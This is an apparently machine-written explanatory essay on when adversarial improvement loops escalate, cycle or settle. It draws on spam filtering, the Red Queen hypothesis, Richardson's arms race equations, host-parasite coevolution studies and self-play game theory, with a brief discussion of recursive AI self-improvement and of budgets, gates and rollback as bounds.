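# Escalation in adversarial self-improvement and the bounding of open-ended loops

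## What is adversarial self-improvement, and what would it mean for it to escalate?

Adversarial self-improvement is a process in which a system gets better by beating an opponent that is also getting better. Parasites and their hosts go through it, as do spammers and email filters, and programs that learn chess or Go by playing against their own earlier versions. It differs from ordinary improvement because the test changes as the opponent improves. An engineer can test every new bridge design against the same load, but a spammer has to get each message past a filter that is being updated, and a trick that worked in March may fail in April because the filter's maintainers have seen it.

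Each turn of the loop starts with a change to the system from a proposer, which may be a random mutation, an engineer or a language model. The changed system then faces the current opponent. If it does better than the old version did, it replaces the old version; otherwise the change is discarded. The opponent then goes through the same steps against the new version. This is an open-ended loop, meaning an improvement process with no built-in final state or stopping condition.

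In biology, co-evolution means that two or more populations each adapt to changes in the other, and the term now covers software as well. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-play" for training in which an agent's opponent is itself, an earlier copy or some relative. The paper lists checkers, backgammon, Go and chess among the successes of self-play, and applies the method to programs that fight for control of a simulated computer.

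### A spammer and a filter

Early spam had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple header filters caught, according to *"In vivo" spam filtering*. Spammers then broke up the telltale words with punctuation and bogus formatting tags. Some filters began removing these before scanning and counting their presence as further evidence of spam. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a similar exchange in machine learning. A spammer learns which words a filter reacts to and gets through by writing "che4p" instead of "cheap", until the maintainers retrain the filter on newly collected spam and "che4p" also becomes a sign of spam. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), spammers stopped disguising text in 2005 and put the message inside an attached image, where a text classifier could not read it. Researchers then built detectors that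 used the images' visual features.

People in the field call this an arms race, often a perpetual one, but an arms race can go on forever in quite different ways.

*Escalation* is a continuing rise in both sides' capability or spending, whether or not either side gains a lasting advantage. If the share of spam delivered depends only on the gap *a* − *d* between the spammer's skill at disguise, *a*, and the filter's skill at detection, *d*, then that share stays the same when each side adds ten points a year. In an invented example, the spammer spends $1 million and the filter company $10 million in the first year, and one spam message in a hundred gets through. Five years later they spend $5 million and $50 million, and one in a hundred still gets through. Neither can go back to its old budget, because the other side's new tools would easily beat the tools that budget paid for.

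Real figures fit parts of this story. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and that spammers and the merchants they advertise gross about $200 million a year worldwide. The cost would be much higher, it adds, without private investment in anti-spam technology. Google claimed that its protections blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and that new machine-learning models caught around 100 million additional spam messages a day. In a later post, *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Google credited a new language model with blocking 20 percent more spam. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a count of blocked messages can rise because spammers send more. According to the same post, users also reported 35 percent fewer scams in their inboxes than in the previous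 holiday season, which, if accurate, is a relative gain for the filter rather than a standstill. The effort has plainly grown, but determining whether the share of spam delivered has stayed flat would take a consistent measurement over many years.

In *cycling*, strategies keep changing but return to earlier ones, with no lasting gain in strength. In the same setting, suppose the filter has only enough computing power to inspect either the text or the pictures in each message.

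| | Filter inspects text | Filter inspects pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in text | blocked | delivered |
| Spam in a picture | delivered | blocked |

This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against what the opponent is doing now. If spammers send text, the filter's best response is to inspect text. The spammers' best response to that is to send pictures, the filter's next best response is to inspect pictures, and the spammers go back to text. Both sides are back where they started, despite their work and the several rounds each has won.

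*Convergence* is change that dies out as both sides approach a stable strategy or mixture of strategies. The stable point here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. No single box in the table qualifies, since in every box one side would rather switch. A mixture does. Let *p* be the fraction of spam sent as text and *q* the fraction of messages in which the filter inspects text. The delivered share is then

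*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If *q* is one half, the share is one half whatever the spammer does, and if *p* is one half, the filter can't change the share either. When both are one half, neither side has a reason to change its proportion. Individual messages still vary, but the proportions stay constant.

Researchers have worked out fuller versions of this game. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes a 2012 model in which spammer and filter move at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. The 2012 work gives conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and algorithms for computing the filter at that equilibrium. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker and defender who can both adapt fully, and gives a formal reason for the defender to randomise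 between classifiers, much as the filter does in the table. Neither result implies that real spammers and filters, which take turns and respond to each other's moves, ever reach the equilibrium.

The 2016 analysis also drops the zero-sum assumption, which seems right for spam. The fight over a single message may be close to zero-sum, but spam as a whole is not, because money spent on the race is gone whoever wins. Rao and Reiley's total for what spam costs its victims is about a hundred times their total for what spammers take in, so most of what victims lose never reaches a spammer.

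### The Red Queen

The standard name for constant improvement that brings no relative advantage is the Red Queen. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place." His 1973 paper, "A New Evolutionary Law", was about extinction. The contest between adapting species, which the name now refers to, was his explanation for a pattern in how groups of organisms die out.

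Van Valen plotted the logarithm of the number of surviving members against their age for a wide range of groups of organisms. The plots tended to be straight lines. A straight line on such a plot means exponential decay at a constant extinction rate δ, so if *N*₀ members start out, *N*₀*e*^(−δ*t*) remain after time *t*. A species that had already lasted ten million years was about as likely to die out in the next million as one that had just appeared. The rate differed between groups. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a post on the blog network Occam's Typewriter, goes through the 1973 paper and reports that early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones.

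Old lineages are no safer from extinction than young ones, though they should be if adaptation built up a lasting advantage. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also adapt. Each improvement in one species makes life harder for its neighbours, and their responses make life harder for it in turn. Van Valen restated the idea in *Energy and Evolution* (1976) using the example of a forest, where sunlight that one plant absorbs is unavailable to any other. A change in one species' fitness, by which he meant roughly its control of food energy, is therefore matched by an equal and opposite net change across all the species that interact with it, as in a zero-sum game with many players.

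As Occam's Typewriter points out, species can still improve over time under Van Valen's hypothesis while facing the same pressure as before. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of trees that compete for light. They all grow taller and put far more resources into their trunks, but on average they collect the same sunlight as before.

Biologists have since extended the Red Queen idea well beyond fossils. Evolutionary geneticists used it to explain sexual reproduction. If parasites adapt to the most common hosts, parents that shuffle their genes produce rare offspring that escape them. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) sorts what biologists now call Red Queen co-evolution into three modes.

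- In the *fluctuating* mode, parasites track whichever host type is common, rare types do well and become common, and the frequencies swing back and forth. This is cycling.
- In the *escalatory* mode, the outcome depends on the difference between two traits on one scale, like the gap *a* − *d* above, and selection pushes both upwards. Poisonous newts and the snakes that eat them are the example.
- In the *chase* mode, the victim moves away through a space of many traits and the exploiter follows, as with pine cones and the bills of the birds that open them. Neither "escalation" nor "cycling" fits this one neatly.

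A single pair of opponents can shift from one mode to the other. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with a soil bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a virus that infects it. At first, bacterial resistance and viral infectivity both rose. Later the rise stopped, and bacterial and viral types with different specialities kept replacing one another at the same general level. This apparently happened because resistance had come to reduce the bacteria's fitness so much that they could no longer respond by adding more. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more from the start, the same pair always fluctuated. Opponents can thus escalate or cycle depending on how much fitness they lose by escalating, so it is risky to infer a lasting trend from the early rounds of a contest.

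The term "Red Queen dynamics" is easy to misuse because it covers so much. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift* notes that biologists apply it to both oscillation and arms races, while *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* reserves it for an endless rotation of the dominant type. *Getting somewhere with the Red Queen* (Strotz, Simões and colleagues, 2018) calls the Red Queen hypothesis "both familiar and murky". Its useful core is the narrow claim that a competitor must constantly adapt just to keep its relative position. This can be true under either escalation or cycling, so evidence for it cannot show which is occurring.

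Some palaeontologists doubt that the Red Queen metaphor often describes nature. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) argue that it rests on three false assumptions: that adaptation is continuous, that organisms are important agents of extinction, and that living things divide up a fixed quantity of resources. Most organisms get by in less than ideal conditions, and cooperation between species can increase the resources available. Vermeij and Roopnarine found that all three species in a simple evolutionary game adapted continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Their objection is weaker for spam, where each message either arrives or does not and both sides have staff whose job is to respond, but it does apply to any claim that two adapting parties must race just because they share an environment.

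### Two kinds of runaway

"Runaway improvement" can mean two things, and people who worry about one often cite evidence for the other.

In a *self-compounding* runaway, a system improves its own ability to improve, so each gain makes the next one larger or quicker without any need for an opponent. If skill grows by ten percent of its current level at every step, for example, it roughly doubles every seven steps. The case that gets the most attention is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research and that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. They also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own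 successors, and that it is unclear how much the automation speeds up research, so the rate of any compounding is unknown.

An *opponent-driven* runaway can happen without compounding. Suppose each side, on its turn, moves one point past the other, so the scores go 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The steps stay the same size and neither side gets better at improving, but the scores rise forever because each side's progress forces the other's next step.

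Two thought experiments distinguish an opponent-driven race from a self-compounding system. If we freeze the opponent, the race stops as soon as the remaining player is ahead, but the self-compounding system continues. If we instead freeze only the proposer, so that the method of finding improvements never gets better, compounding ends but the race of one-point steps continues.

Rivalry and compounding can combine. If each side moves ten percent past the other instead of one point, the rival still supplies the reason to move, but the steps grow with the level already reached, so the climb becomes exponential. In practice, a rival may matter most because it makes waiting harder. A company whose AI systems speed up its own research could pause to check what they have produced, but pausing would be much harder if a competitor were also using AI to speed up its research. Compounding can also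 end a race. If one side compounds faster, the gap widens until the other drops out, and the winner has no opponent but is still just as able to improve.

### What might hold such a loop

Engineers usually bound an open-ended loop with budgets, gates and rollback. A budget is a preset limit on what the loop may use, such as compute, steps or permitted actions. A gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before the loop adopts it, as when a coding agent that rewrites itself keeps only the versions that do well on a benchmark. Rollback restores an earlier saved state of the system after a bad change.

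All three constrain only the side that adopts them. A filter company can cap its own spending, test its own updates and withdraw a bad one, but the spammer will carry on. These measures may not always be necessary, since a contest that settles or cycles poses a different problem from one that escalates. When does adversarial self-improvement escalate, and what can bound it when it does?

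## When does a race between two adapting sides run away, and when does it settle?

The best-known mathematical treatment of this question is Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races. Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the place of his two equations in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

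### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms that two rival nations hold at time *t*. Richardson supposed that they change as follows:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which the first nation is adding arms. It has three parts.

- *Reaction* (*ky*): the more arms the rival holds, the faster the first nation adds its own. The coefficient *k* measures how strongly it reacts.
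- *Cost* (−*αx*): the more arms a nation already has, the more the fatigue and expense of keeping them up slow it down.
- *Grievance* (*g*): a constant push that does not depend on anyone's arms. It is positive if the nation is dissatisfied and negative if it is content.

The letters *l*, *β* and *h* have the same meanings for the second nation. If both nations scrapped all their arms but kept their grievances, *x* and *y* would be zero for an instant, then start to grow at the rates *g* and *h*. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament without satisfaction cannot be permanent.

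Whether the race settles depends on what happens to a small disturbance. If the second nation's arms stay fixed at *y*, the first nation's arms level off where *ky* − *αx* + *g* = 0, which is at *x* = (*k*/*α*)*y* + *g*/*α*. One extra unit on the second side therefore eventually produces *k*/*α* extra units on the first. Each of those produces *l*/*β* extra units on the second side, so the original unit comes back as *kl*/(*αβ*) units. If this number is below one, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. If it is above one, each round is larger. The race settles when

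*αβ* > *kl*.

The full derivation gives the same condition. Measure both sides' arms from the equilibrium, so that the grievances drop out, and look for disturbances that change in proportion to *e*^(*λt*). The equations then require

*λ*² + (*α* + *β*)*λ* + (*αβ* − *kl*) = 0.

Both solutions for *λ* are real, because the quantity under the square root is (*α* − *β*)² + 4*kl*, which is positive. They add up to −(*α* + *β*), so at least one is negative, and their product is *αβ* − *kl*. If the product is positive, both are negative and every disturbance shrinks. If the product is negative, one is positive and almost any disturbance grows exponentially.

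Suppose costs and grievances all equal 1 and both nations start with no arms. If both reaction coefficients are 0.5, *kl* is 0.25, which is less than the *αβ* of 1, and each side's arms level approaches 2 along the curve *x* = 2(1 − *e*^(−0.5*t*)). If both are 1.5, *kl* is 2.25, which is greater than *αβ*, and each side's level grows without limit along *x* = 2(*e*^(0.5*t*) − 1).

| Time | Arms of each side, reaction 0.5 | Arms of each side, reaction 1.5 |
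|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 295 |

The stability condition does not depend on grievances. In the stable case, doubling both grievances doubles the level at which the race settles, from 2 to 4, but cannot make it run away. In the unstable case, two nations can race even if both are contented. With reaction coefficients of 1.5 and grievances of −1, nations that each hold 1 unit of arms will disarm, while nations that each hold 3 units will keep adding more. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions comes from defensiveness, which in his terms means a large *k* or *l* rather than a large *g* or *h*.

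Only the product of the reaction coefficients affects whether the race settles, so a nation that reacts weakly can offset one that reacts strongly. With *k* = 2, *l* = 0.4 and all other coefficients equal to 1, the race settles, but at the high levels of 15 and 7, because *kl* = 0.8 is close to the limit of 1. Smith points out that three nations can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. If costs are 1 and every nation reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6, any two of them will settle. With all three present, each nation's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, and the race runs away.

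### Reacting to the gap

Richardson also tried a version in which each nation responds to the difference between the other's arms and its own, so that *K*(*y* − *x*) replaces *ky*. This race always settles if costs are positive, because a nation's own arms now reduce its reason to build more. He rejected it as a full description because arms races do occur.

It is still useful here, because the contest between spammers and filters depended on a gap, and so did the race in which each side moved one point past the other. Suppose both sides respond to the gap, and each has a constant push of 1 and no upkeep. If they start level, both climb one point per unit of time forever. If upkeep slows each side by 0.1 for every point it has reached, they level off at 10. Any upkeep proportional to the level reached, however small, therefore ends a race to stay level or slightly ahead.

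This changes if each side aims to be ahead by a percentage. If a side wants ten percent more than its rival, it responds to 1.1*y* − *x*, which gives a reaction coefficient of 1.1*K* and a total braking coefficient of *K* + *α*. If both sides do this, the race runs away whenever *α* is less than 0.1*K*. Whether a small cost is enough to stop a race therefore depends on the kind of lead each side aims for.

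### Delay and saturation

Richardson's nations respond instantly. Real ones need time to find out what a rival has built, vote the money and build something in reply. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, apply the same delay *τ* to the reaction and cost terms. They assume *αβ* > *kl*, so that the race would settle without the delay, and prove that it then settles only if *τ* is below

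π[(*α* + *β*) − √((*α* + *β*)² − 4*D*)] / 4*D*, where *D* = *αβ* − *kl*.

For the example that settled at 2, the critical delay is π/3, or about 1.05, so if the unit of time is a year, a delay of thirteen months is too long. Each side then acts on old information and keeps building or cutting after it should have reversed. The swings first appear in the gap between the two sides, with one above 2 while the other is below, and the lead alternates. This is closer to cycling than to escalation, although the swings grow without limit in the linear equations. According to Faria and Martynyuk, an earlier analysis by Hill had put the critical delay three times too high.

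Whether the swings level off or explode depends on the hostility terms, which in this model can vary with the level of arms. If hostility grows more slowly once arsenals are large, the swings probably settle into a lasting cycle. If it grows faster and faster, there is no stable cycle, and an accident when the delay is near its critical value can set off explosive growth. These results are theorems about equations, without supporting data, and the proof covers only hostility terms of a particular shape.

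Faria and Martynyuk also suppose that hostility has a ceiling, and they hope that this limit on the human capacity for hatred gives such a system a chance to stabilise. But a ceiling on hostility alone would not stop a race in which *kl* is greater than *αβ*, because the reaction terms still grow in proportion to the rival's arms and soon far exceed any fixed amount of hostility.

Such a race ends only if the reaction itself levels off. Suppose that in the runaway example, with reaction coefficients of 1.5, neither nation can build faster than 6 units per unit of time in response to the other. Until about *t* = 2.2, when each side holds 4 units, the race is identical to the one without a limit. Growth then slows, and each side settles at 7 units. Someone who watched only the first two units of time would see growth accelerating and couldn't tell which race it was.

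### Testing the equations against real armaments

Richardson tested his model on the military budgets of the four main continental powers before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces the following grouped budgets from his book, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total |
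|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

Because the two alliances were of similar size, Richardson assumed that they had equal reaction coefficients and equal costs. The sum of the two equations then predicts that the yearly increase in the total, plotted against the total, should lie on a straight line with slope *k* − *α*. The four yearly increases (5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3) lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. Because this slope is positive, *k* is greater than *α*, and pre-war Europe was unstable according to the model.

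This is weak evidence for the model, because a straight line has two adjustable numbers and Richardson had only four points. Adding the sides together also hid who was reacting to whom. France and Russia accounted for about three quarters of the increase between 1909 and 1912, and Germany and Austria-Hungary for more than half of it in the final year. That might be a delayed reaction, but we can't tell from the total. Smith notes that exponential growth can also come from processes inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from two countries both responding to a third.

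Smith's broader complaint is that the model is too vague to fail a test. The coefficient *α* could stand for fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country adjusts towards the forces it wants, and the equation would look the same. Researchers also have to choose how to measure arms, which exchange rate to use and how long a reaction should take. If the equations fit badly, the fault may lie in one of those choices rather than in the model, and a determined researcher can keep changing them until the fit is good. Most surveys of this work have found limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in military spending. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down after that, around the time both became nuclear powers.

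Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for identifying which quantities to look for, above all reaction and cost, than for forecasting a particular race. Biologists can measure both more easily because they can breed one side against the other.

### Lives and dinners

Biologists took up the arms race idea in earnest with Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in a predator changes which prey survive, the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, and the exchange may turn into a runaway escalation. The race is between lineages, such as foxes and rabbits, over evolutionary time, not between one fox and the rabbit it is chasing. Smith points out that this process is very like Richardson's, although Dawkins and Krebs did not cite Richardson and used no equations.

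Dawkins and Krebs thought the two sides often face unequal selection pressure. They called one reason for this the life-dinner principle: a rabbit dies if the fox catches it, but the fox only misses a meal if the rabbit escapes. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits, so they should tend to be ahead.

They also listed possible outcomes of a race. One lineage may drive the other extinct. One may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may reach an optimum, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. Extinction has no counterpart in Richardson's equations, where both nations always remain in the contest.

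For decades, few people formally tested the life-dinner principle. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) modelled it in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* and found that the effect of predators' rarity often outweighs it. Predators are usually much rarer than their prey, so an individual rabbit may seldom meet a fox, while every fox has to hunt constantly. Dawkins had already named this the rare-enemy principle.

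In the model, each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, a fraction *p* of attacks succeed, and a predator's risk of starving is *b*/(*ap*). A small *b* means that predators can afford to fail. Selection turns out to be stronger on the prey only when

*b* < (*ap*)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (predators' other death rate ÷ prey's other death rate).

Suppose predators attack once per unit of time, half of the attacks succeed, and both species die of other causes at the same rate. If the species are equally numerous, the life-dinner principle holds for any *b* below 0.25. If there are a hundred prey for each predator, *b* has to be below 0.0025, so predators must be almost immune to starvation. If neither species dies of other causes, selection is equally strong on both for any value of *b*.

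McLean and colleagues then let running speeds evolve on both sides, with the faster animal winning each encounter. Selection on speed is strongest when the two species are about equally fast. It is proportional to *e*^(−*d*²/4), where *d* is the difference between their average speeds, measured in standard deviations. At a difference of three standard deviations, selection on both species is about a tenth of its maximum. A rabbit that is slightly faster than other rabbits gains little if every fox can still catch it easily.

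Because of this, the success rate of attacks often settles at an intermediate value. Both species may still keep getting faster at the same pace, as in the Red Queen's race, so a steady success rate does not show that the race is over. When prey are very numerous, the predators can get so far ahead that nearly every attack succeeds. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the drawbacks of being fast, so nothing in it could stop the speeds from rising.

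### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, evolve quickly enough for researchers to follow a race from its beginning in the laboratory. Researchers can also store samples and run a time-shift test, in which they expose bacteria from one date to phages from earlier and later dates. In an arms race, later phages infect more of the earlier bacteria, and later bacteria resist more of the earlier phages. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains that if selection fluctuates instead, phages do best against bacteria from the recent past and less well against older ones.

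In early experiments with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, coevolution mostly stopped almost at once. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, studies of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* found between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is a new resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it. Coevolution ended when a mutation changed the surface molecules that the phage attaches to, and the phage could not evolve a way to infect the mutant bacteria. The biologists Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin concluded that bacteria have more evolutionary options than phages do.

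Buckling and Rainey showed in 2002 that this was not a general rule. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with one of its phages for about 400 bacterial generations and saw persistent cycles of resistance and counter-defence. The bacteria became able to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages to infect a wider range of bacteria. *Molecular evidence of parallel evolution in a cyanophage* describes this as the first observation of long-term co-evolution of this kind and reports that replicate populations diverged substantially from one another.

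Some biologists remained unconvinced that such races are common. The 2012 paper *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* argues that demonstrating them has "proven elusive", because in many long-running cultures the bacteria and phages reached a stable state, with the bacteria about as dense as they would have been without phages.

Even the *Pseudomonas* race gave way to fluctuation in the experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, as theory suggests it should. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* notes that resistance or infectivity could in principle increase forever, but that growing fitness costs and physical limits can stop the increase.

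Experiments that change the conditions are more informative about causes than observation alone. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports that in environments with more food, resistance to phages reduces the fitness of *Pseudomonas* less, and the bacteria and phages evolve faster and acquire broader resistance and infectivity. The paper's experiment moved bacteria and phages between rich and poor environments at three different rates. As the title states, rapid switching held the race back by impeding selective sweeps, in which one advantageous mutation spreads through the whole population.

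How often the two sides meet also matters. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) let the bacteria and phages evolve together in small containers of soil, where selection normally fluctuates. Mixing the soil brought the two sides into contact more often and turned the fluctuation into an arms race. Their simple mathematical model gave a similar result for anything that increases the bacteria's exposure to phages. In Richardson's terms, more contact acts like a larger reaction coefficient and more food like a smaller cost coefficient, though none of these experiments measured his coefficients.

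Mixing the two sides can start an escalation, but it can also make it more likely that one of them dies out. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, compared mixed and unmixed cultures at high and low levels of resources. Phages were more likely to die out in mixed cultures and where resources were low. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a review, predicts that arms races between bacteria and phages will very often end in high costs and the extinction of one side.

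Laboratory results may exaggerate how often escalation happens. On the leaves of horse chestnut trees, phages were most infective to bacteria from the recent past and less infective to bacteria from four months earlier in the season, a pattern of fluctuating selection. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* contrasts this with the arms races that are more common in laboratory time-shift tests. Laboratory cultures usually offer plenty of food and a single enemy, conditions that favor an arms race.

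### Newts and garter snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha* carry tetrodotoxin in their skin, a nerve poison that blocks the channels through which sodium enters nerve and muscle cells. Newts from some populations have up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill ten to twenty people. Some garter snakes can eat them anyway because mutations make the poison bind less well to the sodium channels in the snakes' muscles. But resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly.

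Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 places along more than 2,000 kilometres of western North America. They measured the poison in 383 newts and used existing tests of how much a dose of poison slowed 2,449 snakes. For each place, they calculated how much of its normal speed an average local snake would keep after eating a local newt. They counted the two sides as matched if the result was between 15 and 85 percent, because small differences in poison or resistance could then still affect which animals survived. Outside that range, either every snake would cope or every snake would fail, so neither species would exert selection on the other.

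More poisonous newts generally lived alongside more resistant snakes, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But the two were mismatched at ten of the 28 places, and in all ten the snakes' resistance exceeded the newts' poison. The newts were not too poisonous for the local snakes to eat at any of the 28 places.

In six of the ten places, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes were about as resistant as their ancestors, so the race had apparently never started. In the other four, in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, the newts were moderately to highly poisonous and the snakes were the most resistant known. There the race seems to have escalated until the snakes could resist more poison than the newts had. At one of these places, Willow Creek, a change to a single amino acid in the sodium channel accounts for the snakes' extreme resistance. Such a simple mutation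 can spread quickly, so the snakes may have pulled ahead in very few steps.

Selection for more poison probably disappeared in these newts. Once every snake can eat every newt without harm, a newt with slightly more poison is no safer than its neighbours. McLean and colleagues found the same effect in their model of running speeds. The newts had not reached a physical limit, at least not one that holds for the whole species, since newts elsewhere were more poisonous still.

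The survey is also evidence against the life-dinner principle, under which the newts should be ahead. Hanifin and colleagues suggest that prey this dangerous may reverse the usual inequality, because a snake that attacks the wrong newt can die as well as lose a meal.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from many places at roughly one time, so the history has to be inferred. The six places with mild newts and ordinary snakes might have had a race long ago, after which both traits declined because of their drawbacks. Hanifin and colleagues think this less likely because they found no mismatched places with intermediate levels, which they would expect if some populations were still declining. A later study, *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (2020), confirmed that snake resistance predicts how poisonous the local newts are. It also found that the geographic pattern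 of the race closely follows the newts' population structure, so some of the pattern may reflect how newt populations are related as well as the effects of local snakes.

### When escalation is likely

The resources a race uses up are the best-documented brake on it, but they are easy to overlook while the race is going on. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, point out that even the winners of a conflict use resources on weapons and defences and give up other opportunities to have them. This burden may become visible only when the enemy is gone. Birds on Guam evolved without predators and lost defences that were presumably a burden to maintain, and when people introduced the brown tree snake, it wiped them out.

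How heavy a burden it takes to stop a race depends on how strongly the sides react to each other. Richardson's condition compares the two, and the phage experiments suggest the same relationship, since escalation became more likely both when resistance burdened the bacteria less and when they met phage more often. The intensity of a rivalry is therefore not enough to predict its outcome. Even mild rivals may keep escalating for a very long time if doing so burdens them very little, and fierce ones may settle if the burden rises steeply.

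The outcome also depends on how far the trait can grow. In the model of McLean and colleagues, running speed has no upper limit and no downside, so both species can keep getting faster forever. Real traits usually have some limit, but a race can look exactly like a runaway until it reaches that limit. The limit for newt poison was evidently far off, since some populations of newts and snakes had raised their poison and resistance by up to a thousandfold.

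Finally, the side that is behind must be able to respond and benefit from doing so. The *E. coli* races ended because no mutation would have let the phages respond. The newts at Willow Creek could probably have become more poisonous, but a small increase would not have saved them. Escalation is therefore most likely between rivals that react strongly, give up little for each step, have no nearby limit and stay matched closely enough that the next small improvement decides some of their encounters.

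## Why does a fixed objective fail when the opponent adapts?

A biologist can measure a newt's poison in milligrams without testing it on a snake. Running speed and military budgets also have their own units, so an observer can tell whether they are rising. Chess skill has no such unit, so the only way to find out how well a program plays is to have it play an opponent, and the result depends on which one. The instruction "perform well" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the opponent. The choice hardly matters in contests where any opponent gives the same ranking, but in others it matters so much that there is no best player.

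### One game, many objectives

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats a game as a function *φ*(*v*, *w*) that takes two agents and returns a positive number if *v* tends to beat *w*, a negative number if it tends to lose, and zero if they are even. Swapping the agents reverses the sign, so *φ*(*v*, *w*) = −*φ*(*w*, *v*). For example, if *v* wins 70 percent of its games against *w*, one can set *φ*(*v*, *w*) to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which makes *φ*(*w*, *v*) equal to −0.2.

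When the opponent *w* is fixed, *φ* gives every possible *v* a score, which a training algorithm can try to raise like any other objective. A different opponent gives different scores, so a game is a collection of objectives, one for each opponent. An opponent that adapts keeps replacing the objective during training.

The definition assumes that both players choose from the same set of agents, but spammers and filters do not. The usual remedy is to let each player take both roles in turn. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) does this for games such as chess, where White and Black have different positions.

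Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games have both, but the pure cases show what each part does.

### Transitive games

In a transitive game, every agent has a single rating *f*, and the result of a match is the difference between two ratings:

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*).

The term *f*(*w*) is the same for every *v*, so the agent with the highest *f* does best against every *w*. Weightlifting works this way if the score is the difference in kilograms lifted, since a lifter would train the same way for every rival.

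Even here, a fixed opponent can be a poor trainer. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, converts a rating difference into a probability of winning:

*P*(*v* beats *w*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))/400)).

An agent that gains 100 Elo points on an equal opponent raises its win rate from 50 to 64 percent. If it is already 800 points ahead, the same gain raises it from 99.0 to 99.4 percent, which is hard to detect. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the training signal then vanishes, much as selection for running speed weakens once every fox can catch every rabbit. Self-play solves this by supplying an opponent of about the right strength at every step. In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor has also improved against everyone else, so repeated wins of this kind are real escalation.

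### Cyclic games

In a cyclic game, the average of *φ*(*v*, *w*) over all opponents *w* is zero for every agent *v*, so any win against one opponent comes with losses to others.

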